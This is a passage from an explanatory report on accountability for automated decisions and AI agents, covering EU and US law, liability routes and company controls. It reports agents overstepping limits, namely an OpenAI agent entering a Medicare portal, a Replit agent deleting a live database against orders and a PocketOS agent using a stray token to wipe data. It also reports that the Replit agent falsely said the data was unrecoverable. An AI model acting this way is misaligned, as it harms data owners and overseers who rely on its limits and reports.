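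The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would keep the three exceptions but rewrite the one for contracts, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" even if a person could have made it. Regulators have read the present exception more narrowly. The Article 29 Working Party wrote in its guidelines that automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist. A bank with enough loan officers to read its applications therefore has a weak case for leaving refusals to software under the present law, but could do so under the proposal.

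The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an annotated edition of the law, lists the original Article 22 as still in force in the EU but repealed in Britain.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has moved in the opposite direction for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), describes algorithms as increasingly replacing "functions that managers usually perform", such as assigning tasks, setting pay and evaluating work. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker equally, "shall be taken by a human being".

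Article 10(5) is the closest rule in EU law to the maxim. Dismissing someone is a management decision by almost any definition, and the article has no exception for contracts, consent or other laws. It also covers more than formal dismissal. According to the directive's introductory text, restricting an account includes limiting a worker's access to assignments, so a company would risk breaking the rule if it kept a driver's account open but let its software stop offering her rides.

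The directive applies to companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It covers work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. The work can be physical, such as delivering meals, or entirely online, such as labelling pictures. The directive excludes services that mainly rent out property or resell goods. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because platforms often classify their workers as self-employed. A warehouse that uses similar software to manage ordinary employees is not a platform, so its staff must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and national employment law.

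The table compares what the European laws require when a ride-hailing company's software suspects a driver of fraud.

| Law | Can the software suspend her by itself? | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978 | No, if an automated profile of her behaviour is the only basis | The information and reasoning, and a chance to contest them |
| EU directive of 1995 | Yes, under the contract exception with suitable safeguards; national law could also wait for her to object | An explanation of the logic involved |
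| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, with safeguards in the law itself if a law authorises it |
| British act of 2025 | Usually, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it |
| Platform Work Directive | No | Written reasons by the day the suspension starts, and a reply within two weeks if she asks for a review |

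The directive does not define how much thought a person must give a decision to count as having made it. An employee who confirms 300 suspensions in an afternoon could satisfy the wording of Article 10(5), although the Amsterdam judges' reasoning would count against her employer. Other provisions make such cursory approval harder. Companies must employ enough people to oversee their systems. Those people must have the training and authority to override the systems, and they are protected from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, and it must involve workers' representatives. If it finds that decisions have violated someone's rights, it must prevent this from happening again, if necessary by abandoning the system.

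A worker can also discuss a decision with a contact person competent to explain it. Some self-employed people who count as business users under another EU law have neither this right nor the right to a review, but a human must still decide whether to suspend them. Data regulators can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

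Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Trade unions fear that some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, 2026).

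About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. In the 23 countries that missed the deadline, most platform workers cannot yet use the directive directly against a private company and still depend mainly on the GDPR and existing national law. On deadline day the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, but such cases take years and the workers do not receive the fines. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers.

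### Employment bills in American states

American workers have no federal equivalent of Article 22. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them of wrongdoing. These are self-reports, and the survey may have attracted people with a grievance. But if the second figure is even roughly right, a person who checked the cases beforehand could have caught many mistaken deactivations.

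California came close to adopting a rule like Europe's. In 2025 its legislature approved Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on software, a human reviewer would have had to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file or a supervisor's evaluation. The Platform Work Directive does not specify these steps.

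Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about unchecked software, but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even harmless tools. He also pointed to new regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which address some of the same issues.

Those regulations require less. They gave businesses until January 2027 to tell people when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in important decisions, including decisions about jobs. People can generally opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. A Californian employer can therefore let software dismiss someone and offer human review afterwards, much as a British company can. The agency did set a demanding standard for human involvement. A reviewer must know how to interpret the software's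 output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

### Military force

American policy does not require a person to approve every target a weapon attacks, even when the attack could kill someone. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

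The human judgement can therefore come earlier, when engineers design the weapon and a commander decides where and when to activate it. For most autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the project before formal development begins and again before the armed forces start using the weapon. Some defensive systems do not need this review, including supervised ones that protect ships or bases from incoming missiles, where an operator's approval could come too late. Wiener described this problem in 1960, and the department's answer resembles the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, since both make people answer for the limits they set in advance. The directive is also easier to change than a statute, because the department can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in an urgent military need.

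The United States and China have made a firmer commitment on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, each government published an account of the meeting affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statements were political and had no means of enforcement.

The record of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 is less clear. China's published account called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but did not single out weapons in that phrase. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling reporters that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026),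 found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. Without a text, nobody can tell whether "involvement" would require an officer to approve each strike or only to switch on an autonomous weapon and let it choose its targets.

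## Who is liable for what an AI agent does, 2024 to 2026

Laws that require a human decision apply before software does any harm, while liability law determines who must pay afterwards. Several companies may have contributed to an AI agent's mistake, including the developer that built the model, the deployer that gave the agent its task and the business at the other end of the transaction. A deployer may also try to blame the software itself, as an airline did in a Canadian case about a chatbot.

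### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims made after the journey. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, then applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay.

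Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost money as a result.

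Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

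Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. His decision sets out the calculation, which contains two addition errors. The fares and taxes it lists give damages of C$670.88, so the errors cost Moffatt C$20.

Lawyers have cited the case widely, but it is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private-law scholars, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless even though the airline had not said what kind of chatbot it used, so his decision offers little guidance on how much testing would have been enough. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the decision as a modest extension of earlier law, which had held people liable for automated tools with preset instructions.

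In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some data that was not public, though the government said it had not accessed personal information. OpenAI had no customer to share the blame with. The agent ran on an internal model in training, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

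The portal belonged to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. The dates below come from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past training runs |
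| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, 29 of them after its security team had written up the incident. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

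OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the company also apologised on 29 September for the incident and for its response. The apology also covered activity involving three other public bodies, including Victoria's health department, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

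A week later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with incomplete information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more. An organisation cannot make a claim if it does not know an agent has harmed it, and usually only the developer has the records.

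The government accepted some criticism too. The prime minister's department (PM&C) led a review with several other agencies. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate, but it also found that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit this kind of incident. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It now plans to introduce an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

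OpenAI has thus been accountable for the breach in the sense that it has explained itself to people who could judge it. It is harder to say whether OpenAI is liable, because a claim for negligence requires a loss and the agent took little of value. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. The main losses were probably staff time and the work of closing the portal and moving its data.

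Criminal law raises a different problem, because Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who meant to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agent to enter the portal, and the agent is not a person. The review's recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar offence for AI, liability would depend on what precautions the developer took, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the breach.

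### A deleted database

In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The customer, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business that organises events for software companies, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

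Lemkin blamed the product, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely agreed. Masad wrote publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised a refund. He also said Replit had begun to separate customers' test databases from their live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

Lemkin may deserve some of the blame for letting an experimental agent work where it could reach live data. But Replit did not yet separate development work from live data automatically, and it could add that protection for all its users at once. Lemkin and Replit's chief executive settled the matter in public posts within days, which was easy because the data was recovered. If the data had been lost for good, a refund of Lemkin's fees would have covered very little of the damage, and he would have needed a legal claim to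 recover the rest.

### One mistaken order

Suppose the manager of a laundry business tells an AI purchasing agent to order 10 washing machines at $1,000 each. The agent orders 100. The seller's software accepts the order, and the seller delivers all of them. The laundry can resell the 90 it doesn't need for $60,000, which is $30,000 less than they cost. The laundry is the deployer, and it rents the agent from a developer for $50 a month.

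Someone has to bear the $30,000. The table gives the five main legal routes by which one party might make another pay.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the deployer | The order came from software the laundry was using, and the seller could reasonably treat it as the laundry's order | The laundry, unless the seller had reason to notice the mistake |
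| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates | The laundry, unless the developer was careless and their contract allows a claim |
| Employer-style liability | Someone working for the defendant committed a legal wrong in the course of the work | The laundry |
| Strict liability | The defendant was responsible for a thing or activity in a special category, and it caused the harm | The laundry today; the developer under one proposal |
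| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused a kind of damage that the law covers | The laundry, because it has lost only money |

### Attribution

The laundry cannot refuse to pay the $100,000 the seller wants merely because its manager never saw the order, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two programs to make a contract that no person has reviewed. If the agent is a tool, the laundry has ordered 100 machines, just as if it had typed an extra zero.

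The laundry might do better by comparing the agent to a human buyer. An employer is bound by what its buyer agrees to only if the buyer had authority. Actual authority comes from the employer's instructions, which here covered 10 machines. Apparent authority comes from anything the employer did that led the seller to believe the buyer could place the order. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's commentary on agents that act for consumers, predicts that the answer will depend on both kinds of authority and on which confirmations the agent's workflow included. If the laundry had given the agent an account with the seller and no spending limit, the seller could argue that it reasonably believed the order was genuine. If the seller knew that the agent had a $20,000 spending limit, that argument would fail, and the seller would have to take back the surplus machines and pay for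 the wasted delivery.

The seller may also bear the loss if the mistake was obvious. In many American states, a buyer can cancel a contract because of its own serious mistake if the seller knew or had reason to know of it. If the agent had attached a note reading "ten machines for our new branch" to its order for 100, a sales assistant who read the note would have called the laundry. But if the seller's software had accepted the order without anyone reading the note, a court would first have to decide what the seller knew.

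Singapore's highest court faced this problem in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had caused trading programs to make sales at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The court asked what the programmer of the software that profited had known or believed when he wrote it. It found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake of this kind, and held that the exchange should not have cancelled the trades. This method works when a programmer has written a rule about prices, but it is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because perhaps nobody wrote a rule about quantities or even thought about them.

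### Negligence and California's AB 316

After paying the seller, the laundry may try to recover its $30,000 from the developer. It would have to prove that the developer was careless, for instance that it did nothing after other customers reported wrong quantities. The evidence for this is in the developer's files.

*AI Agents & Liability*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, identifies two central questions for such claims: who is best able to prevent the harm, and what counts as reasonable care. In this example, all three companies could easily have prevented it. The laundry could have set a spending limit, the developer could have made the agent compare the order with the instruction, and the seller could have asked for confirmation of unusually large orders. A court might divide the fault, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and the driver. If it found the developer 40% at fault, the developer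 would pay $12,000 and the laundry would bear the remaining $18,000.

What counts as reasonable care is also changing. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. A deployer could therefore argue that it took more care by relying on the check than by requiring a person's approval, even though a court might once have thought it careless to let an agent act without that approval.

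Two obstacles might defeat the laundry's claim even if it proved carelessness. Its contract with the developer may limit damages to a year's fees, which would be $600. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs someone only money, unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship. Moffatt's claim fell within one exception, for people who reasonably rely on a misleading statement.

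Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that it acted on its own, as Srinivasan (2026) explains in a commentary published by the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The law would also stop a company in California from arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

AB 316 bars the defense that an AI agent acted by itself, but it does not create a new right to damages. The laundry must still prove every part of its claim, and the developer may still present evidence about what caused the loss, what it could have foreseen and who else was at fault. A developer could revive much the same defense by arguing that nobody could have foreseen an agent turning 10 into 100. That argument should fail if the court asks about the general type of mistake, since anyone who builds a purchasing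 agent can foresee that it may get a quantity wrong. The argument is stronger when an agent does something far removed from its task, as when a request for research on medical spending ended in a security breach.

A white paper from Stanford University's centre for legal informatics concludes, much as California does, that a system's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap between developer, deployer and user (summarised for the law firm Jones Walker by Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*).

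### Employer-style liability

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. Applying it to AI agents would help people harmed by one, because they would not need to show what the deployer or the developer had done wrong.

Vicarious liability does not fit AI agents neatly, because it makes an employer liable for a wrong that someone else has committed. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot commit a wrong of its own unless a legislature makes it a legal person. A court could avoid this difficulty by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable. OpenAI might then be liable for the Medicare breach as if a researcher on its staff had entered the portal while working on the assigned question. OpenAI could reply that an employer is not liable for an employee who goes off on a project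 of his own, but that reply seems weak because the agent was still pursuing the task OpenAI had set.

This route doesn't help the laundry if the agent counts as the laundry's own worker, since the laundry cannot claim from itself. It might argue instead that the agent was the developer's worker on loan, like a temporary typist from an agency. When the worker is a person, courts settle such disputes largely by asking who controlled the work. The laundry chose the task and the developer determined how the agent would carry it out, so each could argue that the other was in control.

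### Strict liability and the law of animals

Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for dangerous animals and unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under that approach, strict liability would not apply to a program that buys washing machines.

Some people want to extend no-fault liability to AI. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever runs a model should be responsible for what it does, under both criminal and civil law. A company that offers its model as a service would be liable even if it rented the hardware, and a person who downloads and runs a model would be liable for what that copy does. The developer in the example runs the model itself, so it would owe the $30,000. If the laundry had installed a free model on its own computer, the laundry would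 bear the loss.

This rule is easy to apply and gives the developer a strong reason to prevent mistakes, but it gives the laundry less reason to set a spending limit. The developer would have to charge careful customers for the losses of careless ones, or refuse to let its agents buy anything expensive.

A group at Harvard proposed a more selective approach in 2026, classifying AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), the aim is to make liability fall on "whoever actually holds the leash". Under the common law, a man who kept a wild animal such as a wolf had to pay for the harm it did, however well he had chained it. A man who kept a tame animal such as a dog generally had to pay for a bite only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone before.

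A purchasing agent with a good record and a low spending limit would be treated like a dog. The laundry would be liable to outsiders for the agent's mistakes only after some warning, such as an earlier order for the wrong quantity. An experimental model without the usual safeguards, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, would be treated more like a wolf, and its keeper would be liable regardless of its precautions. This distinction seems sensible. It would also reward developers for testing their agents and limiting what they can do, if that moved an agent into a less strict category.

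The analogy is weaker in other respects. A dog remains the same animal, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the laundry may not notice. A model that is harmless with access to a calendar can also be dangerous with access to a bank account. Control of an agent is usually split between the laundry, which decides what it may buy, and the developer, which can retrain it or switch it off.

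### Product liability in Europe

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The European Union settled the question in a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and treats the software's developer as the manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones.

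Under the new directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A developer remains liable for defects caused by its own later updates. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

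The directive does not help the laundry, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used exclusively for professional purposes, so it would not have covered Lemkin's business records either. A private customer whose agent bought 100 washing machines would also get nothing, because, like the laundry, she would have lost only money. But if the agent also controlled the laundry's machines and overheated one that burned a customer, she could claim from the agent's developer without proving that anyone had been careless.

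The European Commission had proposed another directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. This AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, if the claimant showed that a company was at fault, it would also have let courts presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business in the laundry's position must therefore rely on its contract and on national law, which differs between member states.

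### Losses that nobody clearly has to bear

The laundry's case is simple because only one agent was involved on its side. Suppose its agent had passed the job to a second company's agent to find suppliers, and that agent had asked a third company's agent to negotiate a discount for large orders. If 10 became 100 along the way and no record shows where, the laundry may be sure that one of the three developers is at fault and still be unable to prove a case against any of them. AB 316 stops each developer from blaming its own software's autonomy, but not from blaming another company. Srinivasan argues that laws like California's assume a straightforward chain from developer to deployer to user. She wants policymakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that make it possible to trace what happened.

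The laundry would probably bear the loss. No court would have found it responsible, but it paid for the machines and could not make anyone else reimburse it.

A seller could be worse off if it cannot find the buyer. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers programs that keep trading after all record of their owner has disappeared, whether by accident or because the owner wanted to avoid tax. If such a program ordered 100 machines on credit and never paid, every route in the table would fail because there would be no one to sue. Fagan suggests that the law should make whoever first takes control of an ownerless program its owner. The government or private charities could offer a bounty when the program is not worth the effort of taking control. The new owner would be responsible for the program in future, but the seller might still not be paid for the machines.

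### Does deployer liability let developers off?

In most versions of the example, the laundry pays. Critics object that this is too lenient on developers. The laundry cannot inspect or correct the model, while a developer can correct a mistake for all its customers at once. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents* (Just Security, October 2026) also concludes that current law falls short.

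There is a case for holding the deployer liable first. It knows what the agent is for, decides which accounts the agent can use, and profits from the work. An outsider such as the seller can easily identify the deployer, whereas finding the developer's mistake might take years of litigation. Deployers that have paid damages can also press developers for better contracts or switch to a competitor.

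That pressure is weakest when losses are small and widely spread. If the same fault cost 1,000 businesses $500 each, or half a million dollars in total, none of them would have much reason to hire a lawyer, and many might never learn that others had the same problem. The developer would pay nothing, so it would have little financial reason to look for the fault. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a laundry that pays $50 a month generally has to accept the standard contract.

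Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks existing law needs only targeted changes. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that AI's distinctive liability problems are limited to complex systems and to systems that benefit third parties. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) discusses people who voluntarily rely on an agent separately from the liability of developers and deployers to outsiders. This distinction affects how much of its liability a developer should be able to limit by contract. The laundry chose the agent and accepted the terms, so there is some justice in holding it to a $600 cap. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI and had never agreed to let the agent access its portal.

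## Named owners, permissions and records inside organisations, 2025 to 2026

Liability law determines who pays after an agent makes a mistake, such as ordering too many washing machines, but a company can decide beforehand who will answer for the agent, what it may do without asking, and what records it must keep. In a survey of executives that Kleppe and colleagues cite, 69% thought that companies would need new ways of managing to hold AI agents accountable for their actions. The question assumes, contrary to the maxim, that a company can hold software accountable. According to SmarterArticles, management guides now tend to advise companies to find a person to be accountable for the agent.

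### Singapore's framework

Singapore published guidance for organisations that use agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable". Companies do not have to follow the guidance, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

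The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do once a company runs many of them. It advises companies to restrict agents before they start, require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and check regularly that this approval still works. It also advises them to define who is responsible for what among their staff and suppliers, because several organisations usually have a part in one agent and it can become unclear which of them is accountable.

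### One owner for each agent

A company can satisfy that advice with a chart of departments. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* makes the stricter recommendation that each agent have a named owner who is accountable for its behaviour as well as its benefits.

Suppose the laundry business has grown to several branches, and its head of purchasing, Helen Marsh, becomes the owner of its purchasing agent. The company puts her name in a register beside the agent's task, the accounts it can use and the amount it may spend. She approves these before the agent starts, and she reads reports on its orders. If it buys the wrong thing, she has to explain to the managing director why it was able to. Like a broker's chief executive under the market access rule, she answers for the controls and not for each purchase. The register also helps with what IMDA calls agent sprawl,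 in which staff create more and more agents that nobody keeps track of.

An owner's approval can go out of date. Kleppe and colleagues warn that companies tend to give successful agents more autonomy or new abilities, and may do so without a full review. Marsh might have approved an agent that compared prices and find six months later that it places orders. Deloitte's *Decision making with AI* makes a related criticism of the charts that many companies use to record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The charts can be a first step, but they assume that authority is fixed. Work with AI also needs rules on who can override the software and how problems are escalated.

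### Limits that an agent cannot ignore

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to choose how to reach a goal. An agent that can look up prices but cannot buy anything has a small action-space, even if it chooses how to search. A company can let an agent choose its own method and still limit the damage it could do by restricting its tools and permissions.

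Written instructions are a poor way to set such limits. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article for IBM, describes what happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A programming agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when some login details did not match. To fix the problem, it chose to delete a storage volume, using an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) that it found in a file unrelated to the job. The deletion destroyed the company's live database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still restoring service to customers.

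The token worked for anyone who found it, so no instruction to the agent could have made it safe. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions. At the laundry, the payment system would block any order above $20,000 unless Marsh approved it. The agent could still order 20 machines instead of 10, but at the resale price in the earlier example the laundry would lose about $3,300 instead of $30,000. The limit would also have to cover the day's total, or the agent could buy 100 machines in five orders of 20.

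Many companies think they have a limit when they have only a warning. Neely (2026), in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task*, points out that a budget alert does nothing unless someone reads it. Amazon's cloud service has begun to offer limits that pause a project when it has spent its allowance, he writes, but only to some customers and mainly for experimental work. Similarly, Knight Capital had a $2 million limit in 2012, but it was not connected to the software that sent the orders. Neely concedes that a sudden stop can do harm, so he thinks companies should plan how to restart and decide in advance which services can tolerate a pause.

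IMDA's framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore software company that used an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the requests into three groups.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
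|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access, questions about progress | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection between programs, correcting how they exchange data | Find the likely cause and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releasing software to live systems, changing security settings or permissions | Nothing |

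The scheme uses engineers' attention where their knowledge matters, and it is easy to explain to an outsider. Its weak point is the first row. Dayos treats every action there as reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will not undo the exposure of what the impostor has read. The person who requests an action also confirms the agent's proposal, so confirmation would not stop an impostor. The audits would not reliably find such a case either. If one reset in 1,000 went to an impostor, a reviewer who checked 100 resets would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each request is, which recreates a problem from American Express and Countrywide, where nobody saw the cases that the program mistook for ordinary ones.

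*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) draws on Wiener to argue that fixed rules may not work at all, because agents act too fast for rules written years earlier or for investigations that finish years later. This is a good argument against relying on Marsh to watch a screen. It is weaker against a spending limit in the payment system, which can refuse the thousandth order as quickly as the first. But a limit covers only dangers that somebody anticipated, and nobody at PocketOS seems to have expected the agent to look for a token.

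### Identity and delegated authority

A payment system can apply Marsh's limit only if it can tell the agent apart from Marsh. If the agent logs in with her password, the records will list the agent's orders as hers. IMDA recommends giving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run as a personal assistant, its own identity and credentials.

The credential should also show whom the agent is acting for. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues described authenticated delegation, in which people give an agent limited permissions and remain accountable for it (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, *From Tool to Agent*, 2026). Some of the technology for this predates AI agents. OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let one website use your account on another, gives a program a token with restricted permissions so it never needs your password. A 2020 extension lets a token name both a person and the program acting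 for them.

Standards for agents that deal with other companies are less settled. IMDA describes the protocols as still maturing. It lists one from Anthropic for connecting agents to tools, one from Google for communication between agents, and separate ones from OpenAI, Google and Alipay for agents that shop or pay. A seller that wants to take orders from any customer's agent may have to support several of these. Passing a job along is harder still, because if the laundry's agent hires a second company's agent, which hires a third, each credential would need to include the name of the person who started the job and the limits she set.

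Even a perfect credential proves only who sent an order. An agent that mistakenly orders 100 machines instead of 10 would still send that order with a valid credential.

### A sample log entry

IMDA also says that companies should log every action an agent takes and make it attributable. The invented entry below shows what the laundry's log might contain if Tom Reilly, who manages a new branch, asked for 10 machines and the agent tried to buy 100.

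| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 7, with its own credential and the version of the model behind it |
| Named owner | Helen Marsh, head of purchasing |
| Acting for | Tom Reilly, branch manager |
| His instruction | "Order 10 washing machines for the new branch" |
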